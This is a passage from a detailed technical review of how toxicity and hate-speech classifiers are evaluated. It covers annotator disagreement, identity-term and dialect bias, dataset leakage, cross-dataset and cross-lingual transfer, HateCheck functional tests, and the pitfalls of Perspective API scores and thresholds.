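The real classifier's F1 falls by 0.13, and its ROC AUC falls from 0.97 to 0.73. Nearly all of the loss is in recall. The perfect program flags only comments that a majority of annotators called toxic. Its recall on the individual votes is 0.41, so the other 59 percent of toxic votes went to comments that the majority considered acceptable, and a majority label discards those votes.

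This is specific to contested questions. After the same adjustment, a perfect program still has an accuracy of 99.7 percent at deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, but only 62.6 percent at judging whether news articles are credible.

The size of the fall is uncertain, since the perfect program's F1 is 0.60 or 0.70 depending on how the team estimates slips. The team also checked the method on 577 comments that some people had judged at least three times, using each person's most frequent answer. The method closed only 27 percent of the gap between accuracy measured with single answers and accuracy measured with most frequent answers. It also treats all votes for the minority view as slips if they are rarer than the estimated slip rate, which could erase a small group with a firm opinion. However, the adjusted scores may be too harsh, because someone who wavers between two answers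 might accept either decision.

The perfect program's accuracy is the highest that any classifier could reach, but its F1 is not, although Gordon and colleagues describe its results as upper limits. Flagging one more comment raises F1 whenever the share of people who find it toxic is more than half of the current F1. At an F1 of 0.60, a program would raise its score by also flagging comments that only 35 percent of people find toxic. The ROC AUC of 0.73 is not a strict limit either, because a program with graded scores could rank comments by the share of people who find them toxic, while the perfect program gives only yes-or-no labels.

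### Comments that name a group

Besides disagreement between annotators, another source of error is that toxic comments mention some groups of people far more often than harmless comments do, so classifiers learn to associate those groups' names with toxicity. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (Jiang and Vosoughi, 2020) reprints scores that Perspective API gave to harmless sentences in August 2017. Each sentence began with "I am a", and the table lists the endings.

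| End of the sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| man | 0.20 |
| woman | 0.42 |
| gay man | 0.57 |
| white man | 0.66 |
| black man | 0.80 |
| gay black woman | 0.87 |

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw published an analysis of this failure in 2018, using artificial sentences whose correct labels they knew in advance. According to Jiang and Vosoughi, Jigsaw explained that most training comments containing such terms were toxic, and that annotators had mostly labelled them correctly. The training data contained too few harmless comments with the same words, so Jigsaw gave the harmless ones more weight in training.

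The 2019 data show the same imbalance. Duchêne and colleagues found that 28 percent of the comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8 percent of all comments. A classifier that treats the word "gay" as evidence of toxicity therefore reflects a real correlation in the data, even though most of these comments are not toxic.

Wrongly flagging harmless comments by or about gay people hardly lowers a detector's overall F1. Suppose that 800 of 10,000 comments are toxic, and a detector finds 480 of them but also flags 320 harmless comments, for an F1 of 0.60. If it wrongly flagged 50 more, all by or about gay people, its F1 would fall only to 0.58.

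For this reason, Jigsaw built the 2019 competition around separate scores for each group. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes three versions of ROC AUC and the data, which includes 450,000 comments labeled for the groups they mention.

- *Subgroup AUC* uses only comments that mention the group, and measures how well the classifier separates toxic from harmless ones.
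- *BPSN AUC* compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that do not. It is low if "I am a gay man" tends to score higher than "You are an idiot".
- *BNSP AUC* compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that do not. It is low if the classifier misses attacks on the group.

The competition combined these scores with the overall ROC AUC. Because some of the comparisons are deliberately hard, the winning score of 0.947 is not comparable with the previous year's 0.989. In Duchêne and colleagues' tests, the combined BNSP AUC was about 0.95 or higher for every model, while the BPSN AUC was at most 0.90. The models rarely confused attacks on a group with harmless comments about other things, but they often scored harmless comments about a group as too toxic.

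The competition also didn't stop classifiers from reacting to single words. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* reports that Detoxify gives "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" a toxicity score of 99.7 percent, but 0.05 percent without "stupid".

### Dialect and the annotators' beliefs

A test set can reveal the false alarms on group names because the annotators labelled most of those comments correctly. When annotators make the same mistake as the classifier, the mistake counts as correct. African-American English is the best-known example. Jiang and Vosoughi report that classifiers trained on popular hate speech datasets are twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as tweets in Standard American English. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that the labels were part of the cause, because annotators were less likely to call such tweets offensive when told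 which dialect they were probably in.

In a later study, Sap and colleagues (2022) asked annotators about their beliefs. Conservative annotators, and those who agreed more with racist statements, were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. These ratings are probably stable, so the disagreement deconvolution, which can correct for inattention but not for prejudice, would keep them as real opinions.

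The make-up of the panel affects ratings of other comments too. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 17,280 people rated comments from Reddit, Twitter and the message board 4chan. People who identify as LGBTQ+, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. At least some participants disagreed on 85 percent of the comments. Tuning a classifier to each user improved accuracy by 86 percent on average over a single classifier for everyone.

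Gordon and colleagues later built a system called jury learning, in which moderators choose whose judgements the classifier should follow. In a test that Stanford HAI describes, moderators chose juries more diverse than the full pool of annotators, which changed 14 percent of the toxicity decisions. Many of those changes would count as errors in an F1 score measured against the old majority labels, even though they resulted from the moderators' choices.

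### Agreement by design

A platform could reply that it wants staff and software to apply its rule consistently, not a survey of opinions, so the remedy for disagreement is a stricter codebook and better training. The alphas at GermEval suggest that this can work, but a short definition is apparently not enough. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement, and another in which the moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed about 29 percent of removed posts.

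Strict rules also change what the score means. An F1 of 0.80 against a strict codebook shows that the classifier applies the codebook well, but not that readers would agree with four fifths of its decisions. If a toxic comment is one likely to make people leave, the classifier should predict readers' reactions, and training annotators to ignore their own reactions removes that information. Gordon and colleagues warn that forcing annotators to resolve their differences can also hide disagreement in the raw labels, so their method could not recover it later.

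A news site that wants to keep its readers would probably do better to collect individual reactions and publish how much they differ. Doing so matters little for a research team that counts insults according to a fixed definition.

### Scoring against the spread of answers

A classifier can also predict how many people would object. In 2016, Wulczyn and colleagues trained some models on the share of annotators who saw a comment as an attack and others on the majority verdict. The models trained on shares did better in all four comparisons, even at predicting the majority verdict. For the best type of model, training on shares raised ROC AUC from 0.959 to 0.966 and the rank correlation between the model's scores and those shares from 0.59 to 0.68.

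*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition called Learning With Disagreements, included the spread of annotators' answers in its scoring. One way to do this is to weight cross-entropy, the usual training penalty, by the share of annotators who chose each label. If 6 of 10 annotators call a comment toxic and a classifier gives it a score of *p*, the penalty is −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*). The penalty is 0.67 for a score of 0.60, which matches the vote, and 1.23 for an overconfident score of 0.95. Measured against the majority label alone, the penalties are 0.51 and 0.05, so the overconfident score ranks better. F1 at a threshold of 0.5 does not distinguish the two scores, because both count as toxic.

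Gordon and colleagues point out that a site must still make one decision about each comment, so a program that predicts the spread perfectly can make decisions that many users reject. But predicting the spread lets the site choose its rule openly. In a support group for teenagers, it could hide comments that at least 30 percent of readers find toxic, and in a forum for political arguments, only those that at least 80 percent do. A classifier trained on majority verdicts is poorly suited to either rule, because comments with six toxic votes had the same label in its training data as comments with ten.

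## Tests on other datasets, other languages and HateCheck

Most researchers test a classifier on comments from the same collection as its training comments. A classifier usually scores lower on comments that another team collected, sometimes no better than guessing. The winning GermEval entry lost only about two points on comments about later shows, but the same organisers had collected those comments from the same Facebook page.

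### Topic words and prolific authors

Founta and colleagues estimate that 0.1 to 3 percent of tweets are abusive, so a team that labels 10,000 random tweets might find as few as 10 examples. Researchers therefore look for abuse where they expect it, for instance by searching for keywords, which leaves patterns in the data that are unrelated to abuse. A random split then puts these patterns in both the training and test sets, which inflates the score.

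*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examined about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016 and that many later papers used. Many of the abusive tweets are sexist remarks about women as football commentators, so words like "football" and "announcer" occur almost only in abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the collection and ran it on 500 other tweets that contained "football" or "sport". It flagged 70 percent of them as abusive, although at most 5 percent were. When the team deleted 25 topic words from the collection, the classifier's F1 on the collection fell from 80.5 to 74.7 (out of 100).

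Very few users also wrote most of the collection's hateful tweets. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) reports that one user wrote 44 percent of the sexist tweets and another wrote 96 percent of the racist ones. Based on these shares, a program that recognised these two users and labelled everyone else's tweets as not hateful would have a macro F1 of about 84. A text classifier doesn't see the user's name, but it can learn a person's favourite topics and phrases.

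### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Wiegand and colleagues trained the same type of classifier on each of six datasets and tested each version on the other five. They merged all kinds of abuse into one class. In the table, each dataset is named after its first compiler, except for Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. The last column is the average of the five published scores for each classifier.

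| Training data | Share abusive | Abusive posts that contain an abusive word | F1 on the same dataset | Average F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (Wikipedia) | 9.6% | 77% | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Founta (Twitter) | 14.1% | 76% | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi (mixed sources) | 31.9% | 65% | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Waseem (Twitter) | 35.3% | 44% | 80.5 | 58.4 |
| Warner (mixed sources) | 14.3% | 51% | 71.8 | 54.9 |
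| Kumar (Facebook) | 58.1% | 33% | 70.4 | 62.6 |

Random guessing scores about 50, so 58.4 is poor. But the classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments scored 85.8 on the Founta tweets, only 1.5 points below the one trained on those tweets. Both datasets began as random samples, to which researchers added more abusive posts, and about three quarters of the abusive posts in each contain an abusive word. Researchers chose the topics for the Waseem, Warner and Kumar data, where most of the abuse is less explicit. Sampling method and explicitness vary together across the six datasets, so the comparison cannot show which matters more.

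Arango and colleagues tested two neural networks that had reached F1 scores above 93 on the Waseem tweets, and found a mistake in how each had been evaluated.

- Badjatiya and colleagues had trained one part of their system, which turns words into numbers, on all the labelled tweets, including those they later used for testing.
- Agrawal and Awekar had tripled the hateful tweets to balance the classes before they split the data, so copies of the same tweet landed in both the training and test sets.

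The second mistake is worse than Arango and colleagues suggest. They estimate that, with 15 percent of the data in the test set, a program that memorised the training tweets would find 38 percent of the hateful test tweets. But 38 percent is the chance that a hateful tweet has copies in both the training and test sets, and nearly all the other hateful tweets have no copy in the test set. The program would find about 98 percent, because that is the chance (1 − 0.15²) that at least one of a test tweet's other two copies is in the training set.

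Arango and colleagues corrected both mistakes and then made the test harder. The table gives macro F1 scores for three classes (sexist, racist, neither) in the first two rows and for two classes in the others.

| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues' model | Agrawal and Awekar's model |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure, with the mistake | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Mistake corrected | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No author in both training and test sets | 43.9 | 34.9 |
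| Tweets from another dataset (SemEval 2019) | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| The same, after limiting tweets per author in training | 51.6 | 54.1 |

For the last row, the team allowed at most 250 tweets per author and class, and added hateful tweets from a third dataset. F1 for hateful tweets on the SemEval data rose from about 21 for both models to 53 and 62, but a program that flags every tweet has an F1 of 59, because 42 percent of the SemEval tweets are hateful. The retrained models mainly flag far more tweets, and only 45 and 48 percent of their flags are correct. Recall averaged over the two classes, which doesn't reward a program for flagging everything, fell from 54 to 53 percent for the first model and rose from 53 to 60 percent for the second. Limiting the tweets per author therefore helped only the second model, and only a little.

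This remedy also requires knowing who wrote each tweet. The SemEval organisers refused to share that information, citing privacy law and arguing that detectors should focus on language, not users.

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) also trained models on one dataset and tested them on others. They concluded that how well a model works on a new dataset depends mostly on the type of model, its score on the dataset it was trained on and the category it detects. Toxicity, abuse and offensive language transfer better than hate speech, because people often express them with recognisable words. This fits the good transfer between the Jigsaw and Founta data. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a 2021 review, concludes from such studies that researchers had "severely overestimated" how well their models would work on new data.

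### From one language to another

Most labelled data are in English, so one option for other languages is to train a multilingual model on English. Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, tested this with tweets and Facebook posts in English, Italian and Spanish. "Zero-shot" means that the training data contain no labelled examples in the test language. Nozza chose datasets with consistent definitions, so differences in labelling are unlikely to explain the results. The table shows macro F1 for hate speech against women.

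| Training language | Tested on Italian | Tested on Spanish | Tested on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.808 | 0.463 | 0.545 |
| Spanish | 0.337 | 0.839 | 0.558 |
| English | 0.449 | 0.546 | 0.559 |

Much of the loss comes from swear words. *Porca puttana* combines the Italian words for "pig" and "whore", but people use it like "damn it". In one harmless test tweet, it expresses astonishment that someone could break a washing machine. English has no expression that works the same way, so a model trained on English and Spanish treated the words literally, as an insult to women. Of 294 Italian test tweets with this or a similar expression, it classified 9 correctly, while a model trained on Italian classified 291 correctly. The Spanish word *puta*, which can also be an exclamation, caused a smaller gap, 58 percent correct against 82 percent.

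These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary tweets, because the organisers collected tweets by keyword, and such expressions occur in 29 percent of the Italian test set and 78 percent of the Spanish one. The Italian model's near-perfect score may also come from a shortcut, since annotators labelled all 276 tweets with *porca puttana* as harmless, and a model could learn to label any tweet containing the phrase that way.

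A little data in the target language helps a lot. When Nozza added 25 Italian tweets, 1 percent of the Italian training set, to the English and Spanish data, macro F1 on Italian rose from 0.440 to 0.660.

For hate speech against immigrants, Nozza got a very different result. The model trained on English scored only 0.368 on English tweets, while the one trained on Italian scored 0.635 on the same tweets. The English model had learned to react to hashtags such as #SendThemBack, which the organisers had used to collect the data and which the Italian model had never seen.

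In a much larger study, *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on hate speech datasets in 14 languages, one language at a time, and tested each version on all 14. About half of the posts in most of their test sets are hateful, so guessing gives a macro F1 of about 50. Models trained and tested on the same language scored 90 or more for English, French, Arabic, Spanish, German and Turkish. The English model scored 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German. Between less similar languages, some scores were below chance, such as 42 for the Bengali model on German and 38 for the Chinese model on Arabic.

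Some of these languages have little training data. The Persian training set has 2,060 posts and the Malay one 3,403, compared with about 9,000 for English. The table shows how different training data affect scores on these two languages and four others.

| Test language | Training on one language | Training on all 14 | Training on a group of languages that transfer well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 83 |
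| Malay | 78 | 62 | 80 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 83 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 90 |
| English | 96 | 98 | 97 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 96 |

Pooling all the training data raised scores on English and Spanish but lowered them by 12 to 16 points on Persian, Malay, Bengali and Hindi. Training on related languages worked better, and Urdu was a particularly good source, with scores of 85 on Hindi and 79 on Bengali. The scores in the last column are somewhat optimistic because, as Bokaei and colleagues acknowledge, they chose the groups using test scores from the first experiment. Some test sets are also small. The Persian one has 230 posts, so a 3-point gain amounts to about seven posts.

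Similarity between languages was the best predictor of transfer among the factors measured (a rank correlation of 0.46). It doesn't explain everything, since a model trained on Indonesian scored 79 on Persian. Each language also has its own dataset, with its own annotators and topics, so a low score on another language partly reflects the change of dataset. In the posts the team read, detection of slurs and death wishes transferred well even between distant languages. But the Urdu model missed sarcasm in Bengali that the Bengali model caught, and the Spanish model missed a Chinese post that used a story about an emperor's downfall to disparage women.

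### HateCheck

A score on another dataset shows that a detector fails but not what it fails on. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) therefore wrote their own test sentences for *HateCheck*, each testing one ability and often paired with a contrasting sentence. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of "I hate women", which a detector should flag, and "I hate pizza", which it should not.

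The team chose the abilities that HateCheck tests, which they call functions, by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work against online hate. They kept 29 functions with clear right answers and left out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. They wrote sentence templates and inserted the names of seven groups, such as women, Muslims and disabled people. Five annotators checked each sentence, and the team removed any sentence if fewer than four agreed with its intended label, along with others from the same templates. This left 3,728 test cases, 2,563 of them hateful.

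HateCheck tested four detectors. Two were BERT models, one fine-tuned on tweets labelled by Davidson and colleagues and the other on tweets labelled by Founta and colleagues. The third was Perspective's identity-attack score as of December 2020, with a threshold of 0.5. The fourth was SiftNinja, another commercial product. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the functions.

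| Function | Correct answer | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hatred ("I hate [group]") | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Slurs used as insults | hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Digits in place of letters | hateful | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |
| Harmless swearing | not hateful | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Praise ("I love [group]") | not hateful | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
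| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Replies that quote hate to condemn it | not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Reclaimed slurs | not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| All hateful cases | hateful | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All other cases | not hateful | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

Perspective recognised nearly all explicit hatred but also flagged 96 percent of the sentences that negate hate, probably because it reacted to "deserves to die" regardless of the rest of the sentence. SiftNinja passed 96.2 percent of the same negated sentences, but only because it flagged so little that it missed 91 percent of the hateful cases. A pass rate on harmless sentences therefore means little without the pass rate on their hateful counterparts.

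Reclaimed slurs are slurs that members of the targeted group use for themselves, often affectionately. The BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets correctly labelled 17 of 19 such uses of one racial slur as not hateful, but none of 32 uses of two slurs for gay men. It seems to have learned a fixed label for each slur. A moderation tool with this weakness would remove posts by the people it should protect, and one that mistakes quoted hate speech for hate speech would remove replies that object to it. The same model correctly classified only 35 percent of the sentences about women, compared with 69 to 74 percent for each of the other six groups, although the sentences were identical except for the group named.

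### How a good F1 can coexist with total failure on one function

The two BERT models had macro F1 scores of 70.8 and 70.3 on held-out tweets from their own datasets, but a reader could not tell from these scores that the models misclassified almost nine in ten negated sentences, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". Such sentences are presumably rare in a random test set of tweets, and errors on a rare type of comment barely change F1, as with the false alarms on comments about gay people.

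Negated sentences have little effect on the overall score even on HateCheck, which deliberately includes them. Perspective got only 5 of the 133 right, and its F1 for hateful cases, calculated from the table, is about 0.84. If it had got all 133 right and nothing else had changed, its F1 would have been 0.86.

An F1 of 0.84 isn't a good score on HateCheck, because 69 percent of the cases are hateful and a program that flags everything scores 0.81. HateCheck is useful for its pass rates by function, not for an overall score. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only the absence of one weakness. All the cases are short, clear sentences without context, so a detector that passes most of them may still do badly on a random sample of tweets.

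### HateCheck in other languages

Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) extended the test to ten languages in *Multilingual HateCheck*, which has 36,582 cases. Native speakers adapted the sentences instead of translating them word for word. The team left out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of the ten languages. They fine-tuned a multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets and tested it on these cases.

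| Language | Macro F1 on held-out tweets | Macro F1 on Multilingual HateCheck | Negated hate, % correct | Replies quoting hate, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.7 | 69.5 | about 35 | about 40 |
| Italian | 76.3 | 69.6 | 34 | 38 |
| Portuguese | 73.3 | 68.5 | 19 | 22 |
| German | no training data | 68.9 | 29 | 32 |
| Mandarin | no training data | 71.5 | 44 | 44 |
| Arabic | no training data | 59.4 | 18 | 10 |
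| Hindi | no training data | 58.1 | 10 | 17 |

The model did worse than a coin toss on both functions in all seven languages, including the three it was trained on, so the failure on negation isn't mainly a problem of transfer between languages. Transfer explains more of the differences between languages. In Hindi and Arabic, the model flagged far too much, labelling more than half of the positive statements about groups as hateful. Surprisingly, Mandarin had the highest macro F1 of all ten languages, even though the training data included no Mandarin. Röttger and colleagues suggest that the underlying language model was pretrained on more Mandarin than Hindi or Arabic.

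*HateCheckHIn* (2022), a separate test for Hindi, has 28 functions from the English version and six new multilingual ones. All the models in that study did very poorly on the multilingual cases.

### Different definitions or worse models

A low score on another dataset may show only that its annotators used a different definition. Suppose 150 of 1,000 comments are offensive, and 40 of these attack a group. Another 10 attack a group in polite words. If all 50 attacks on groups are labeled hate speech, a perfect detector of offensive language would flag the 150 offensive comments, miss the 10 polite ones and get an F1 of 0.40. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) combines sixteen datasets in four languages and merges hate, offensive language and abuse into one class. It warns readers to keep this simplification in mind when they compare datasets.

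In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the dataset from the effect of the language. They trained a multilingual BERT on OLID, a collection of English tweets labeled for offensive language, and tested it without further training on MLMA, a hate speech dataset in three languages.

| Test data | Macro F1 | Macro F1 of flagging everything |
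|---|---|---|
| OLID, English | 0.795 | not given |
| MLMA, English | 0.431 | 0.47 |
| MLMA, French | 0.366 | 0.44 |
| MLMA, Arabic | 0.254 | 0.42 |

Changing the dataset while staying in English lowered the score by 0.364. Changing the language as well lowered it by a further 0.065 for French and 0.177 for Arabic. Ren and colleagues attribute the first drop mainly to differences in annotation standards. MLMA's compilers searched for words that name groups, and its labels cover a lot of indirect discrimination without swear words, while OLID's labels focus on profanity and insults.

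Different definitions probably account for part of this loss, and the high share of offensive tweets in the English MLMA test set, 88 percent, accounts for another part. On OLID, the detector found 68 percent of the offensive tweets. If a quarter to a third of the OLID test tweets are offensive, its macro F1 implies that it wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the inoffensive ones. With the same two rates on the MLMA test set, its macro F1 would be about 0.61. So the change in class balance alone would produce roughly half of the loss of 0.364. Ren and colleagues conclude that class balance matters more than the distance between languages.

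They also tried to recover the lost performance by retraining the detectors on 500 labelled tweets per language from MLMA. Macro F1 rose to 0.684 on Arabic and 0.608 on French, but only to 0.510 on English. The retrained detectors did much worse on their original task, and the one retrained on English MLMA tweets fell from 0.795 to 0.435 on OLID. Mixing old and new training data limited the drop on OLID to between 0.03 and 0.04.

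Other recent work suggests that better models and training data narrow the gap between datasets. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports that larger models did better on datasets they had not trained on. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that a language model fine-tuned on many English hate speech tasks at once matched and often beat specialised classifiers. In *PersonaHate* (2026), the best detectors trained on synthetic posts had an F1 above 70 percent on three of four benchmarks, even though the benchmarks define their labels differently. These results suggest that differences in definitions explain only part of the gap.

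Several of the failures also have nothing to do with definitions. No definition of abuse covers 70 percent of the tweets that mention football or sport. Arango and colleagues' models did no better than guessing on tweets by new authors, although the same annotators had labelled them. "No Muslim deserves to die" isn't hate speech under any of the definitions in these studies. A developer who attributes a low score to definitions can check this by relabelling a few hundred of the other dataset's comments under the original codebook and scoring the detector again.

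## Perspective API: one toxicity score used for many purposes

People who use Perspective API run its classifier on comments that its developers did not collect, often to measure something other than toxicity. Jigsaw launched the free service in 2017, and by 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day, including some from the comment section of the *New York Times*. Political scientists have used its toxicity score to measure incivility in Congress, and AI companies have used it to choose training text for language models. The score suits some of these purposes much better than others.

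### What the score means

Perspective API scores a text from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for each of several narrower attributes, such as insult. The model receives only the text, with no information about the discussion, the writer or the target, so "you old fool" gets the same score between friends as between strangers. It also ignores everything after the first 501 characters, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say is missing from the published documentation. If a long comment turns abusive only in its last paragraph, its score reflects the polite beginning.

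Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues report that the annotation instructions let annotators call a comment toxic if either part applied. Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that rudeness reliably drives people away, and cite a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. This matters for studies like *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (2025), which uses the score to measure incivility in tweets about climate because Jigsaw's definition refers to people leaving.

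The number is also easy to misread as a percentage. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic. Suppose this worked perfectly, so that 70 percent of the comments with a score of 0.7 in that dataset were toxic. Real discussions contain far more harmless comments for every toxic one, so more of the comments with a score of 0.7 are harmless. If *s* is the score and *q* is the share of toxic comments in the discussion, the chance that a comment with that score is toxic is

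*sq* / (*sq* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*))

| Score | Half of comments toxic | 10% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8% |

The last column roughly matches Wikipedia's talk pages, where 0.9 percent of comments were personal attacks. The formula assumes that the toxic comments in a discussion resemble the toxic ones in Jigsaw's dataset, and that the harmless comments resemble the harmless ones. On other kinds of text, the true figures could be higher or lower.

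### Choosing a threshold

Because the score has no fixed meaning, users have to choose the threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) report in *Toxic Bias* that this threshold is usually between 0.5 and 0.7, and that Perspective's documentation recommends 0.7. They also mention a study of ethnic insults on YouTube that used a threshold of 0.9 on the identity attack score. Hartmann and colleagues point out that researchers often leave the threshold out of their papers. Readers then cannot tell how severe a "toxic" comment was.

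Some researchers check their choice of threshold. *Characterizing Twitter Users Who Engage in Adversarial Interactions against Political Candidates* (2020) uses 0.7, which the team had already validated for precision. The team warns that the method may miss many tweets with some kinds of hostility, so the paper also includes results at other thresholds and a large sample coded by hand. For *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021), crowdworkers labelled randomly selected tweets, and the team tuned the threshold to match their labels. The team found the same patterns when it raised the threshold to 0.6 or 0.7.

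In *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments*, Lee and Kim (2026) collected 1.85 million comments on videos about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris from the weeks after their 2024 debate, and kept those with a Perspective score of at least 0.578, the 90th percentile. A percentile cutoff selects a tenth of the comments from any discussion, polite or hostile, though it avoids the question of what 0.578 means. If 30 percent of the comments were uncivil, the cutoff would miss two thirds of them even if Perspective ranked the comments perfectly. Lee and Kim then took the 62,598 selected comments whose writers had at least three comments above the threshold, and asked GPT-4.1 whom each one attacked. This step left out any attacks that Perspective had scored below the threshold.

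### Tweets from Congress

In *Incivility or Invalidity?*, Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) tested how well the toxicity score measures political incivility by comparing the scores of congressional tweets with human coding of the same tweets. Hartmann and colleagues report that the highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. This figure is generous because the threshold was fitted to the test tweets.

At a threshold that finds half of the uncivil tweets, an F1 of 0.33 or less means a precision of at most 0.25, so at least three in four flags would be wrong. The result also implies that at most about 20 percent of the tweets were uncivil. A threshold of 0 flags every tweet and gives an F1 of 2*q*/(1 + *q*), where *q* is the uncivil share, and this was also no higher than 0.33. If the share was close to 20 percent, Perspective did no better than a program that flags everything. If it was 5 percent, such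 a program would score only 0.10, and Perspective's ranking of the tweets was clearly useful. The maximum F1 alone does not show which share is closer to the truth.

*The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* reported a much better result, also on tweets. Where the crowdworkers agreed, Perspective had an F1 of 0.73, an accuracy of 0.91 and a ROC AUC of 0.95. Leaving out the tweets that people disagreed about raised all of these numbers, but the crowdworkers also used Jigsaw's own definition of toxicity, whereas the coders of the congressional tweets looked for political incivility. Members of Congress probably swear less than other Twitter users, and an accusation like "My opponent would sell your children to the highest bidder" is uncivil without containing a rude word.

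Lee and Kim cite Gervais and colleagues as a precedent for their 90th-percentile threshold, although an F1 of 0.33 is a reason to doubt that such a threshold selects the most uncivil comments. YouTube comments are probably cruder than politicians' tweets, so the score may work better on them, but that should be tested separately.

The result bears more directly on *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022), which applied the classifier to all 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress since 2009 and found a 23 percent rise in incivility over a decade. The trend could be real even though the classifier labels single tweets poorly, because some errors average out over a million tweets. But the poor labels make the size of the trend hard to interpret.

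Suppose 100 of 1,000 tweets are uncivil, and a classifier finds 50 of them and wrongly flags 150 others, for an F1 of 0.33. If its error rates stayed the same, the number of uncivil tweets would have to rise from 100 to about 238 for its flags to increase by 23 percent, from 200 to 246. The same increase could occur with no change in incivility if harmless tweets of the kind the classifier flags, perhaps about wars or shootings, became more common. An average of the scores has the same weakness. Hand-coding a few hundred tweets from the beginning and end of the decade would show whether the error rates had changed.

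The score may work better for comparing people than for labelling single posts. Hopp, Vargo and colleagues (2020), in *Correlating Self-Report and Trace Data Measures of Incivility*, asked people how often they were uncivil in political discussions online. Those who said they were uncivil also tended to post content that Perspective scored as uncivil. Two of the four researchers worked at Jigsaw.

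### German tweets and their translations

A threshold that works in English can be far too strict or too lenient in another language. Nogara and colleagues compared scores for 2.7 million random tweets from eleven European countries and 1.2 million German and 1.5 million Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The table gives the median toxicity scores.

| German texts | Median | Compared with | Median |
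|---|---|---|---|
| Random tweets from Germany, Austria and Switzerland | 0.075 | Random tweets from the other countries | 0.023 |
| Vaccine tweets | 0.132 | Italian vaccine tweets | 0.026 |
| Vaccine tweets, averaged by user | 0.212 | Italian vaccine tweets, averaged by user | 0.048 |
| Vaccine tweets | 0.132 | The same tweets translated into English | 0.012 |

The team machine-translated the tweets into English to test whether German speakers had simply been ruder about vaccines than Italians. In a sample of 10,000 tweets from each language, the German originals scored 0.085 higher than their translations at the median, while the Italian originals scored almost the same as theirs. Machine translation can soften insults, but that would have lowered the Italian scores too. The results were similar when the team translated Italian tweets into German and English.

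As a check that didn't depend on translation software, the team scored the summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia pages that exist in both English and German. The German summaries scored significantly higher for toxicity than the English ones, although encyclopedia summaries are rarely toxic.

The German scores also repeated more often than expected. Scores have many decimal places, so two tweets should rarely have exactly the same one, but the ten most common scores accounted for more than 10 percent of the tweets from the German-speaking countries. The team ruled out several possible causes.

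- Letters such as ä and ü were not responsible, because German tweets without them had the same spikes and Swedish tweets had none.
- Particular words did not explain the pattern either. Two classifiers trained to predict from the words which tweets had one of the repeated scores did no better than guessing.
- Summaries in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese showed no spikes.

Nogara and colleagues suspect a fault inside the model, which they could not examine. The bias lasted at least a year, since they scored the random tweets in September 2022 and the other texts in late 2023. Spikes in the scores make it harder to correct for the bias by raising the threshold for German, because moving the threshold past a common score changes the labels of many tweets at once.

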